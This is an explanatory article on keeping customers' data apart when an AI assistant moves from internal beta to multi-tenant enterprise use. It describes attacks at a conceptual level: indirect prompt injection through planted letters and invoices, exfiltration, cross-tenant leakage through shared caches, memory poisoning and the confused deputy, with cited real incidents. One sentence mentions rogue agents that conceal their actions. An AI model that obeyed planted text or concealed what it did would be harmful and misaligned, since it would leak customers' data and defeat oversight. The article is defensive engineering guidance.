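# Tenant isolation in AI assistants: what to establish before moving from internal beta to enterprise customers

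## What changes when an internal assistant is opened to many customers?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. An LLM assistant combines an LLM with software that finds documents for it to work from, carries out actions and shows the answers to a person. Companies often build an assistant for their own employees first, and they are its only users during this internal beta. If the assistant proves useful, the company may sell it to other organisations. Each customer organisation is then a tenant, which shares the same running system with other tenants. Promotion is the decision to give tenants access to the assistant.

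Once the assistant is opened to many customers, it holds the files of organisations that have no reason to trust one another, and it has to keep those files apart on every request. The screens, the model and the search can all stay the same, so a user would notice little difference.

A fictional vendor has two customers, an insurer called Alder and a hospital group called Birch. Birch treats Alder's policyholders and bills Alder, and the two renegotiate their prices every year. Both have loaded contracts, price lists and internal memos into the assistant, so their files cover the same operations and sums, and often the same patients, even though the two customers have opposing interests in the negotiations.

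### One request, from login to answer

Suppose a claims manager at Alder types: "What is the most we will pay Birch for a hip replacement?"

When a user logs in, an identity provider, a service that confirms who somebody is, checks her password and issues a token. The token is a short signed record that other software can verify and that she cannot alter without invalidating the signature. *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a sample assistant for clinics and hospitals. Its tokens carry a user identifier, the user's clinic (the tenant), a role such as physician, and an expiry time, by default one hour after issue.

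The web application passes her question and token to the orchestrator, the ordinary code that coordinates everything else. In Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution*, the orchestrator searches the stored documents before it calls the model, a step called retrieval. When Alder uploaded its files, the software had split each one into short passages, called chunks, and converted each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. The orchestrator converts the question in the same way and picks the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. Real products add more stages. Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey, combines this kind of search with keyword search, re-ranks the results with a second model and filters them again before it writes an answer with citations, the firm's then technology chief told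 The Stack, a trade publication.

The orchestrator now assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive for this response: the vendor's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the retrieved chunks and the question. The model has no connection to the document store. If the chunks included a Birch memo by mistake, the model would receive it as more text on the right subject and would very likely use it.

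The model may return an answer or request a tool, which is a function the software can run, such as a database query or an email. Here the tool might look up what Alder paid Birch last year. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes this exchange as a sequence of model steps, tool calls and responses that ends at the first step without a tool call. A single question can therefore set off several searches and queries that the user never sees.

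The answer then goes to the screen, often through a filter for forbidden content. The software stores the conversation so that it can interpret follow-up questions, and it writes logs for debugging and billing. It may also keep a longer-term memory of facts and preferences, as the AWS sample does.

Alder's identity enters this chain once, at login, but almost every later step touches data that could belong to Birch, whether in the index of chunks, the payments database, the stored conversations or the logs. Ordinary code has to pass the tenant's identity to each of them. The model should not do this, because its output varies and can be changed by hostile text in its context, as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Implementing tenant isolation using Agents for Amazon Bedrock in a multi-tenant environment* argues.

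### The boundary between tenants, and the rules inside one

Tenant isolation means that no tenant can read, change or infer anything that another tenant does or stores. Industry definitions often cover only access. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation*, for instance, requires that one tenant be unable to access another's resources. The definition here is stricter because it also covers inference. Birch would benefit from learning that Alder's staff had begun asking about a rival hospital group, even if Birch never saw a document.

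Tenant isolation differs from the permissions within a single customer's organization. In Microsoft's healthcare example of such permissions, clinicians may see their own patients' data, finance staff may see only financial data, and a clinical auditor may see all patients' data. Birch's administrators would write rules like these for their own staff, change them when someone moves to another ward, and make exceptions. The vendor controls the boundary between Birch and Alder, and the only exception is material that all tenants may search, such as a general medical reference.

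A system can keep tenants apart but get permissions within a tenant wrong, or the reverse. Giving Birch its own database keeps Alder out, but a hospital porter might still be able to read every patient file in it. The reverse failure is easier to overlook. A careful scheme of roles can establish that the Alder manager is a genuine user with the right to search contracts, but the search can then run over every tenant's contracts. AWS's *SaaS Tenant Isolation Strategies* (2024) makes it a founding principle that login and authorization do not amount to isolation, because a user who has passed both may still reach another tenant's resources.

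### Separate copies or shared parts

The vendor has two basic ways to keep Alder and Birch apart. In a siloed design, each tenant gets its own copy of the system, with its own database, index and servers, perhaps in its own cloud account. In a pooled design, the tenants share these parts, and the software checks on each request what belongs to which tenant.

Silos are easier to defend but cost more to run. If no network route leads from Birch's copy to Alder's, a mistaken search query in Birch's copy can't reach Alder's data, and an outage at one customer probably won't affect the others. AWS observes in the same whitepaper that twenty separate accounts may be manageable, but a thousand would strain the whole operation. Each copy needs capacity that sits idle when its tenant isn't using it. Each new customer needs new infrastructure, and releasing and monitoring the software across many copies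 takes more work.

Language models strengthen the financial argument for sharing, since the computing power for training and running models is generally the largest expense in such systems, according to Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions*. Arceo and Narsing calculate that with N tenants and M model endpoints (running copies of a model that software can call), the cost of full duplication is proportional to N × M, while the cost of sharing is proportional to M. A vendor with 200 tenants and three models would run 600 endpoints with full duplication and three with sharing. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because three shared endpoints need more hardware as traffic grows. Still, that hardware is added in line with actual use, and a vendor whose prices had to cover 600 mostly idle endpoints would struggle to compete with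 one that shared them.

Most real designs mix the two, which AWS calls a bridge. Axonius, a security company with hundreds of customers, considered all three options and stayed with silos, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Axonius built secure multi-tenant AI agents on Bedrock AgentCore*. Each customer has a dedicated agent attached to that customer's private network. In a pooled design, tenant separation would have depended entirely on application code. But Axonius also separates tenant-specific material in its knowledge base by filtering on metadata, the labels attached to stored data, and it calls its models through a common cloud service. A customer who is told that a product is siloed should therefore ask which parts of it are.

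AWS's clinic sample, by contrast, has separate document stores only for its basic and premium tiers. The clinics within a tier share a store, and a filter on the clinic's identifier restricts each search. A vendor can also pool most customers and sell a silo at a higher price to those who insist on one. Birch might have to insist on one, since some heavily regulated industries require a separate database for every customer.

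The fictional vendor's customers, Alder and Birch, share one index, one set of tools, one log store and one model, so only checks keep them separate.

### What the beta could not test

If 400 of the vendor's employees used the assistant for nine months and nobody saw another organisation's document, that is almost no evidence of isolation, because there were no other organisations' documents in the system.

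Arceo and Narsing's condition for a safe search makes the reason exact. A document *d* may reach user *u* in answer to query *q* only if

relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit,

where θ is the search engine's cut-off for relevance and P is the access policy. For a system with tenants, P contains two questions: does the document belong to the user's tenant, and may this user read it under that tenant's own rules? In a beta the answer to the first question is yes for every pair of user and document. Code that checks it properly, code that checks it wrongly and code that never checks it at all return identical results. Nine more months of use would not tell them apart.

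Arceo and Narsing also measured how often code without the check leaks data between tenants. With a single tenant, the rate would be zero. They created three artificial tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some overlap in subject, then sent 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked for another's material. Unchecked search returned at least one forbidden chunk in 98 to 100% of cases. Because the queries deliberately sought forbidden material, this figure doesn't estimate ordinary leakage. In a separate benchmark, built so that different tenants' documents looked nearly alike to the search engine, 52% of queries leaked.

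The vendor does learn other things from the beta, such as answer quality, response time and cost. If departments had different permissions, the beta also tested the second half of P. But unless the vendor creates artificial tenants, the first real test of the tenant boundary comes with paying customers. This happened in 2025 at Asana, a maker of work-management software, where a flaw in a new AI connector could expose one customer's data to another.

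The single tenant is one of several conveniences that a beta allows and promotion takes away.

| What the beta assumed | Why that was tolerable | What becomes false at promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Users are trustworthy | They were employees, and the company knew each of them | Anyone with an account at Alder can go looking for Birch's data |
| Documents are mostly trustworthy | Colleagues wrote most of them | Tenants load letters, invoices and web pages from outsiders, who may plant text meant for the assistant |
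| One broad service credential will do | Every record it opened belonged to the same company | It opens both tenants' records, so one wrong query crosses the boundary |
| One index can hold everything | A stray search result came from a colleague's file | A stray result may be another customer's secret |
| Debug pages can stay open | They helped the developers | Customers and strangers may find them, along with the prompts, file names and error messages on them |
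| Staff may read all logs | The logs held the company's own conversations | The logs hold Alder's claims and Birch's patients |
| Beta data can stay in the stores | It was where it belonged | The vendor's own files sit in a system that outsiders search |

The first two rows correspond to different attackers, a malicious user inside one tenant and an outsider who never logs in. The credential row is easy to underrate. Arceo and Narsing note that agents call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's, so the database receives a request from "the assistant" that doesn't show it was made for an Alder employee.

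If beta data stays in the system, the vendor becomes a third tenant that nobody has accounted for. Its old chunks probably have no tenant label, since nobody needed one during the beta. If the new search code treats a missing label as "no restriction", Alder and Birch can both retrieve the vendor's own salary reviews. Treating it as "no access" makes search safe, but the files remain in the store, where they could still be reached by other means. Arceo and Narsing advise attaching the label when a document first enters the system, which for beta data means deleting it or loading it again.

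Some of these assumptions can fail while a tool is still internal. McKinsey's staff had used Lilli for more than two years when CodeWall, a security start-up, aimed an automated attack agent at it in February 2026. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had no login but found public documentation for over 200 endpoints (addresses where programs can call the system). Twenty-two required no login, and one had a flaw that let outside input become part of a database command. CodeWall reports that within two hours the agent could read and write the production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text and the standing instructions that steer Lilli's answers.

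McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says it was fixed within hours. The company's investigation, conducted with an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data. Both accounts can be true, since CodeWall's totals describe data that could be accessed and McKinsey's finding concerns data that was. The totals are still CodeWall's own claim, and CodeWall sells this kind of testing. The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) reasonably treats the flaw as credible and its full scope as unproven.

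These were old weaknesses in ordinary web software, and exploiting them did not require tricking the language model. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed them for over two years. Lilli's database served one firm, but the fictional vendor's holds both Alder's and Birch's conversations, with one set of standing instructions for both. A single flaw of this kind would therefore expose both customers and let an intruder alter the answers each receives.

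## Who are the attackers, and what can each of them do?

Every web product faces intruders like CodeWall's agent, and ordinary security work such as patching and penetration testing deals with them. Opening an assistant to tenants adds two kinds of attacker who use the product much as its designers intended. One asks the assistant questions, and the other writes documents that it reads. A threat model lists what access each attacker starts with, what they want and which boundary should stop them.

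### A user at Birch

A malicious tenant user has a valid account at one tenant and wants another tenant's data. Suppose a contracts analyst at Birch wants to know, before the next price negotiation, the most that Alder will pay for a hip replacement. He logs in normally and receives a genuine token. He can type questions, upload files, use any tools Birch has enabled, and submit code if the product runs it.

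He also sees answers, citations, error messages and response times. He can probably get the model to reveal text that the vendor meant to hide, such as its standing instructions and tool descriptions. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover this material and to keep passwords and keys out of it, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

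The analyst can keep trying for as long as Birch's contract lasts. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of 300 attempts will get through with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A real attacker would probably do better, because he would learn from each refusal. A defense that works most of the time is therefore a poor fit for the boundary between tenants. That boundary needs an authorization check, which is ordinary code outside the model that tests whether this user may read this item.

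His attempts leave a trail under his own name, which should deter an employee of a hospital group but not someone who has stolen his password. If the vendor offers a free trial, a stranger can become a tenant in a few minutes, so it's safer to assume that an attacker can easily get an account.

The analyst may be able to learn about other customers' documents without seeing them. SC Media reports that OWASP has warned that attackers in a multi-tenant system may infer such information even when login controls work.

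### A stranger with a letter

A document-planting attacker has no account. Alder's assistant reads claimants' letters, medical reports, invoices and perhaps web pages, so anyone who can send Alder a letter can get text to the assistant. The attacker hides instructions in that text and hopes the model will follow them, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The attacker may want to obtain data or to cause an action, such as changing the bank details on an invoice.

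This attacker usually doesn't know who will open the letter, what that person will ask or whether the model obeyed. That offers a team little protection, because the attacker can open a trial account, load the same letter and rehearse until it works. A single malicious document can also give the attacker a live channel into a user's chat session, as Lahav (2026) demonstrated against Microsoft Copilot in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*. Through that channel, the researchers could send prompts, read the assistant's replies and choose what to ask next.

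One letter can also give an attacker many attempts, because every search that retrieves it feeds it to the model again. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that planted text in a document store does not expire. Long-term memory in an assistant gives the attacker even more time. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack by Cisco researchers on Claude Code, a programming assistant. A developer copied a software project and approved the installation of a component it needed. The hidden payload then wrote itself into the assistant's persistent memory and settings, where it could influence later sessions on unrelated projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic closed that specific path by removing user memories from the model's standing instructions. Claude Code isn't a shared document assistant, but the same persistence would be possible in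 any product that stores what it has read and later treats it as trusted.

### The same leak across different boundaries

Suppose each attacker ends up with Alder's price ceiling.

An analyst at Birch, one tenant, asks about hip replacements, and the search returns a chunk of a memo that belongs to Alder, another tenant. Tenant isolation has failed because a Birch session has read Alder's data.

The planter gets the price ceiling through Alder's own claims manager. She asks the assistant to summarize a claimant's letter, and hidden text in the letter instructs the model to look up the price ceiling and send it to an outside address. The assistant searches on her behalf, and she is allowed to read the price ceiling, so each authorization check correctly permits the request. The assistant then sends the data to a place the attacker can read, which is called exfiltration. The attack doesn't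 touch Birch's files, so an auditor who examined the boundary between Alder and Birch would find it intact.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes another leak that needed no second account. A single malicious prompt could turn an ordinary ChatGPT conversation into a covert channel that sent the user's messages and uploaded files to the public internet.

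The two attacks need separate defenses. Giving Alder its own silo would stop the analyst's search, and the vendor could then truthfully say that no other tenant can reach Alder's files. But Alder could still lose files to the planter, because the letter, the manager and the price list would all be inside that silo. A model that never followed hidden instructions would stop the planter, but it would still answer the analyst from Alder's memo if a faulty search put that memo in its context.

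### An analyst who also sends letters

Birch is well placed to do both because its invoices to Alder regularly enter Alder's document store and it has an account on the same system.

The analyst could hide instructions in an invoice. When someone at Alder asks about the invoice, the assistant looks up the price ceiling with that person's access and writes it to a component that both tenants' sessions can reach, such as a cache or an internal service. The analyst then retrieves it from his own session. The search filter would not stop this, because Alder's session retrieved only Alder's documents. Blocking outgoing traffic would not stop it either, because the data never left the vendor's network.

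In September 2026, Check Point showed that a stranger could read a ChatGPT user's email through a hidden channel between accounts, though the attack came with caveats (Fadilpašić, 2026, *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*).

A team that assigns the tenant user to its database engineers and the planter to its AI engineers could easily miss attacks that combine the two. The threat model should list every component, whatever its purpose, that one tenant's session can write to and another's can read, because the two attacks could combine there.

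### Clients, tools, staff and heavy users

A user can tamper with the client, the part of the product that runs on the user's machine. If the client decides which search filter to apply or which tool to run, the user can edit it to skip the check. To prevent this, Arceo and Narsing run the whole exchange between model and tools on the server, which they concede adds delay and gives customers less freedom to build their own agent logic. They consider client-side control a pragmatic choice where all tenants are trusted. An internal beta usually meets that condition, so its code may well contain client-side checks that nobody has revisited.

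A faulty tool can leak data without an attacker. Suppose a pricing tool stores recent results for speed and files one under "hip replacement, maximum price" without the tenant's name. If an Alder manager asks for that price and an honest Birch clerk asks an hour later, the clerk receives Alder's figure. A tool can also become malicious after the vendor has approved it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) surveys the security of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting assistants to tools. It describes developers who change a tool's definition after installation to extract data, and suppliers' updates that silently alter what a tool does. Approving a tool once is not enough if its maker can later change it on the server.

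The vendor's own staff can often read logs and databases without going through the assistant or its checks. Once the assistant moves from internal beta to enterprise customers, a curious support engineer can look up a neighbor's hospital record.

Finally, one tenant can use up capacity that all tenants share. If Birch loads ten years of records on a Monday morning, Alder's staff may wait minutes for an answer. An attacker could cause the same delay on purpose or run up the vendor's bill. OWASP calls this unbounded consumption and moved it from tenth to sixth place in its 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The recommended remedy is a quota on requests from any one source. The quota should apply to each tenant as well as each user, because a tenant with 5,000 accounts could otherwise use up the shared capacity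 while every user stayed within their own limit.

### What a team may leave out

Arceo and Narsing exclude four threats: a compromised server, an insider with access to the infrastructure, side channels (indirect clues such as response times), and attempts to copy the model by querying it. Those exclusions are reasonable in a paper that tests a particular design. A vendor that adopts them must tell its customers about each one, because they will otherwise assume protection that doesn't exist.

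An intruder who controls the server is the easiest attacker to justify leaving out of the threat model, because all the checks run there and the intruder could bypass them. A vendor that leaves this attacker out should tell customers that a server compromise could expose every tenant at once, and describe the ordinary security work that makes one unlikely.

Excluding insiders is much harder to defend to a hospital group. The vendor probably can't promise that no employee is technically able to read Birch's data, but it can say which roles can, under what conditions, and whether Birch will see a record when they do.

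Tenant isolation also covers what one tenant can infer about another's data, so side channels such as response times affect how a vendor should word its promise. A vendor that hasn't examined response times may promise that Birch cannot read Alder's documents, but it shouldn't promise that Birch can learn nothing about them.

An attacker who copies the model mainly harms its owner, so a team can usually set this threat aside. The threat becomes relevant to customers if the vendor trains a shared model on their data, because the model can repeat parts of that data.

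Indirect prompt injection has to stay in scope, even though no vendor can promise to eliminate it. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. An honest vendor would tell Alder which sources the assistant reads, what it can do without human approval, and where it can send data. Alder needs those facts to make a sensible decision about its public claims inbox, which it might choose to keep disconnected.

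### How the published threat models compare

OWASP's list for LLM applications, whose latest edition dates from August 2026, ranks ten risks:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (giving the assistant more tools, permissions or independence than it needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
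9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the kind of search that retrieves chunks)
10. Improper output handling

Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that practitioners' judgment determines three quarters of the OWASP ranking and recorded incidents determine one quarter. Constantin puts the number of incidents at 6,639, while Invicti says OWASP analyzed 7,714. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to defend against it, so few clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the incident data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk or if most victims never noticed the attacks.

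For a vendor with many tenants, covering the whole list matters more than following its order. The warning about inferring other customers' documents is in ninth place, under vector and embedding weaknesses, so a team working from the top would reach it almost last, even though moving from internal beta to enterprise customers creates this risk.

OWASP has a separate top-ten list for agents, assistants that plan and act over several steps (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). The planter appears in several entries, including goal hijack, tool misuse and memory poisoning. The list also covers abuse of identity and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, forged messages between agents, cascading failures, and people who approve harmful actions because the agent explained them well. The last entry, rogue agents, covers agents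 that conceal what they do or act on their own initiative, without an outside attacker. A vendor can limit that damage much as it limits a planter's, by restricting what the assistant can reach.

None of the ten headings mentions tenants, although PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* classifies leakage between tenants' stored chunks under memory poisoning. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* explains that one list treats the model as a component of an application and the other treats it as an actor. The fictional vendor's assistant answers questions and runs tools, so its team needs both lists.

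PEACH, a framework from the cloud-security company Wiz, starts from the tenant boundary instead. Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* sets four questions for each interface that customers can use. How complex is it? Do tenants share it, or does each have a copy? What kind of barrier separates them? How well has the vendor built that barrier? Five measures, whose initials form the name, answer the last question:

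- Privilege: tenants and the machines that serve them have minimal permissions.
- Encryption: each tenant's data has its own key.
- Authentication: each tenant's link to the central control software uses its own validated key.
- Connectivity: machines cannot contact one another unless the tenants involved approve.
- Hygiene: the vendor removes stray passwords, logs and software that would help an intruder.

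Wiz developed PEACH after finding flaws such as ChaosDB, which it disclosed in 2021. A customer of Microsoft's Cosmos DB database could open a built-in notebook for running code, gain extra privileges, change the firewall rules and retrieve other customers' credentials. Wiz found gaps under all five PEACH headings, even though the notebook ran in a container inside a virtual machine. For example, tenants' keys were encrypted with one shared key. Wiz concluded that the design might suit a simple interface but not one as complex as a notebook. An assistant that accepts any text, reads any file and runs code is arguably just as complex, so its vendor should expect flaws and give each tenant its own copy of the riskiest parts where it can afford to.

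PEACH describes the Birch analyst well but largely leaves out the stranger with a letter, because a claims department's postbox isn't an interface of the product. Roughly the reverse is true of OWASP's lists, which cover the stranger better than the analyst. As Wiz intended, PEACH also lets the vendor tell customers how it keeps them separate without publishing its architecture.

The threat models do agree that the controls belong around the AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list and works for the security company Exabeam, argues in OWASP's announcement (2026) that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforce limits around it. His recommendations, which Constantin summarizes, include read-only tools, requests that carry the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and everything it can affect, and human approval for actions that are hard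 to reverse. The table applies this approach to each attacker and fault.

| Attacker or fault | Boundary at stake | Kind of control that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tenant user | Between one tenant and another | Authorization checks in ordinary code on every search, tool call and stored item |
| Document-planting attacker | Between text the assistant reads and instructions it follows, then between the tenant and the outside world | Read-only tools, few outgoing routes, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse |
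| Tenant user who also plants text | Between tenants, through a shared component | A separate copy for each tenant of anything one can write to and another can read |
| Tampered client | Between the user's machine and the server | Filters, tool calls and permission checks that run only on the server |
| Faulty or hostile tool | Between tenants, inside the tool | Credentials that open one tenant's records only, and a fresh review of every tool update |
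| Vendor's staff | Between the vendor and its customers | Narrow, temporary access that leaves a record |
| Tenant who exhausts capacity | Between one tenant's workload and another's | Quotas for each tenant as well as each user |

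## How does each request stay tied to the right user and tenant?

An authorization check depends on correctly identifying who made the request. If the software attaches the wrong user to the request, or no user, the check can run as designed and still reveal Alder's price ceiling to Birch. A team should therefore trace how the user's identity reaches each check before examining the checks themselves.

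### Where the tenant's name comes from

When Alder's claims manager sends a question, the server verifies the signature and expiry time of her login token and reads the tenant from it. No other source is safe. Anyone at Birch can type "I work for Alder" into the prompt. They can also change a tenant number in a web address or hidden form field, because they control the browser that sends it. The model's output is also unsafe because hostile text can change it.

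It's easy to let the model choose the tenant by accident. Each tool has a signature, which in programming means the list of values a caller must supply, and the model fills in that list when it requests the tool. Here are a bad and a good signature for the tool that looks up payments:

```
BAD   get_payments(tenant_id, procedure, year)
      model supplies:  tenant_id, procedure, year

GOOD  get_payments(procedure, year)
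      model supplies:  procedure, year
      server supplies: tenant_id, from the verified login token
```

With the bad signature, Birch's analyst only has to get the model to write Alder's tenant number in place of Birch's. The good signature has no parameter for that number. A developer could keep the bad signature and add a check that the model's number matches the token's. That works, but every tool then needs the same check, and somebody will eventually write a tool without it.

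The model still has to supply some identifiers, such as the invoice number when the manager asks about invoice 5512. If the tool searches the whole invoice table, the analyst can try numbers until one matches one of Alder's invoices. The tool should search only the current tenant's invoices.

PAR Technology's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security* describes an assistant that answers questions about restaurant sales. The company first considered putting the customer's business number in the prompt and telling the model to filter by it. Its engineers decided not to rely on this because a model could apply the filter ten thousand times in a row and omit it the next time. That figure is illustrative, not measured, but at that rate about five of the 50,000 queries the finished system has handled would have lacked the filter.

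Once the server has established the identity, it has to send that identity with the request, and each tool and database has to check it again. PAR Technology attaches identifiers for the tenant, the business within it and the individual user to every call, and cryptographically signs the whole request. If someone changes the tenant identifier in transit, the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the call.

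A signature like this proves that nobody altered the request after signing, but not that the signer had any right to the tenant named in it. If the signing key were in the user's browser, a dishonest user could enter somebody else's identifiers and sign them. PAR also checks that the three identifiers form a registered combination, which would catch a swapped tenant number but not a complete set copied from a real user elsewhere. The signing therefore has to happen on a server that took the identifiers from the login.

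### The confused deputy

An assistant that uses its own wide access on behalf of someone with less is an example of the confused deputy problem, named after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company whose customers shared time on its computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that collected usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user, who didn't have permission to write to that directory, named the company's billing file, which was stored there. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

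Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission for the directory. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators granted the extra permission. Similarly, a payments tool that opens every record becomes wrong at promotion, when Birch's data arrives, even though its code hasn't changed.

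The obvious fixes didn't work well. If the compiler had refused to write to any file in the protected directory, it would have blocked users with good reasons to write there. If it had refused only the billing file, other sensitive files would have remained exposed. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so knowing the billing file's name wouldn't be enough to make the compiler overwrite it.

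In the bad tool signature, `tenant_id` corresponds to the file name, and the assistant's broad credential corresponds to the directory permission. The vendor can apply Hardy's idea without rebuilding its operating system. The server opens a database connection that reaches only Alder's records and passes it to the tool. The tool can then search only those records, whatever the model requests.

### Credentials borrowed from the user

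A service account is an identity that belongs to a program. The broad credential left over from the beta is probably one. Service accounts are simple and fast, and many older systems accept nothing else, but a database request made through one doesn't identify the user behind it.

A delegated credential gives the assistant part of the user's access. *RFC 8693*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to do this called token exchange. When the manager asks about payments, the orchestrator sends a token service her login token and the name of the tool it needs to call. The service checks the request and issues a new token, which the vendor can restrict to reading Alder's payments through that one tool for five minutes. A faulty or malicious tool then can't use the token to read Birch's records or send email.

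The standard covers both impersonation, where the new token makes the assistant indistinguishable from the manager, and delegation, where the token identifies both of them. Delegation lets an investigator later tell what she did herself from what the assistant did for her, so it is the better choice for a product that acts on its own between questions.

Forwarding the manager's original login token to every tool, instead of exchanging it first, is called token passthrough. NHI Mgmt Group, a publisher on credentials for software, lists it among the central risks in the security guidance for the Model Context Protocol. Any tool that receives the original token might be able to present it elsewhere and do whatever the manager can do.

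The opposite mistake is to send no user identity at all. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the Model Context Protocol doesn't inherently carry user identity from the assistant to the tool's server, so a server with wide privileges may give everyone the same access. The protocol's own guidance (Model Context Protocol, 2025) covers the confused deputy as a risk for servers that pass requests on to other services. A vendor that buys a ready-made connector should find out what identity reaches the service it connects to.

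Standards for recording that an agent is acting for a person are unfinished. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications provide the components but no consistent way to do this across organizations. The draft proposes one field for whoever granted the authority and another for whoever is using it. Until services agree on something similar, two of them may read the same token differently, so the vendor has to test each one.

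Delegated credentials do little against the stranger with a letter, whose hidden instructions would run with the manager's own borrowed access.

### When an email address passes for proof

Token exchange requires the user's token as evidence that the user is involved. ServiceNow, whose software runs help desks and other internal services for large companies, released a connection that required much less evidence. The security company AppOmni reported the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, on October 23, 2025.

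The connection let outside agents send messages to ServiceNow's assistant on behalf of a user. The sender had to present a secret, to show that the message came from an approved integration, and an email address, to identify the user. ServiceNow had shipped the same unchanging secret to every customer. The software then linked the sender to the account with that email address, without asking for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. An outsider with the secret could therefore act as any user whose email address they knew, at any customer where the feature was active.

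Each ServiceNow customer has its own instance of the software, an arrangement close to a silo. The separation didn't help, because all the instances accepted the same secret.

According to AppOmni, impersonation alone achieved little because the attacker could send messages but not read the replies. But ServiceNow also supplied its customers with an example agent that could create records in any table. Posing as an administrator, AppOmni's researcher had this agent create a new account and give it full administrative rights. The agent paused for human approval before each step, but it accepted approval from the user it was supposedly working for, whom the researcher was already impersonating. Human approval therefore protects a tenant only if the software verifies the approver's identity.

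ServiceNow's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), confirms that someone without a login could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The company updated most of the systems it hosts on October 30, a week after the report, and supplied patches to customers who run their own. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of exploitation when it disclosed the flaw publicly in January 2026.

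ServiceNow also replaced the secrets and removed the powerful agent. AppOmni warns that customers may have built the same weaknesses into their own integrations, and recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever software links an outside account to an internal one. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the advice follows from the flaw. An email address identifies a person, just as Tymshare's file name identified the billing file, and knowing the address shouldn't grant any access.

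### Queries that the model writes

A tool like `get_payments` runs one query that a developer wrote in advance, so the developer can put the tenant condition in it. Some assistants instead let the model write queries in SQL, the usual language for databases. Users can then ask questions that nobody planned for, but no developer sees the query before it runs.

Row-level security handles this inside the database. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, and the database applies the rule to every query on that table:

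```
Model writes:   SELECT max(amount) FROM payments
                WHERE procedure = 'hip replacement'

Database adds:  AND tenant_id = 'alder'
```

If the model omits the tenant filter, the result is the same. If Birch's analyst gets the model to query for Alder's rows, the database adds `tenant_id = 'birch'`, no row satisfies both conditions, and the query returns nothing.

The protection depends on how the assistant connects to the database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the owner of a table bypasses its rules by default, so an assistant that logs in as the owner has no protection. The database also needs the tenant's identity for each request, which many systems put in a setting on the connection. Because servers reuse connections, a setting left over from Alder's request could apply to Birch's next one. A query written by the model might also change the setting. A separate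 database account for each tenant avoids both problems but requires managing more accounts.

PAR Technology puts its filter in the query instead of attaching it to the tables. The company serves more than 300 restaurant businesses, and two users at the same chain may need different answers to the same question. In PAR's example, both ask for last week's total sales. The owner of two Chicago restaurants should get $84,000, and a manager responsible for all 200 locations should get $9.2 million.

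Before the model writes anything, ordinary code looks up which locations the user may see and writes SQL that selects only the rows for those locations into temporary, named results. The model receives the column names and data types of these results, but not of the underlying tables, and writes a query to analyze them. The server then combines the two pieces of SQL and runs them as one statement. If a user at business 628 asks for the sales of business 544, the temporary results contain no rows for 544.

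This is much stronger than a filter in the prompt, but PAR overstates the protection when it argues that even a fully manipulated model cannot reach tables it hasn't been shown. In PAR's sample statement, the first piece of SQL reads the underlying tables, so the credential that runs the statement must have access to them. If the second piece correctly named one of those tables, it could presumably read other tenants' rows unless another control stopped it. Table names are often easy to guess, and error messages sometimes reveal them.

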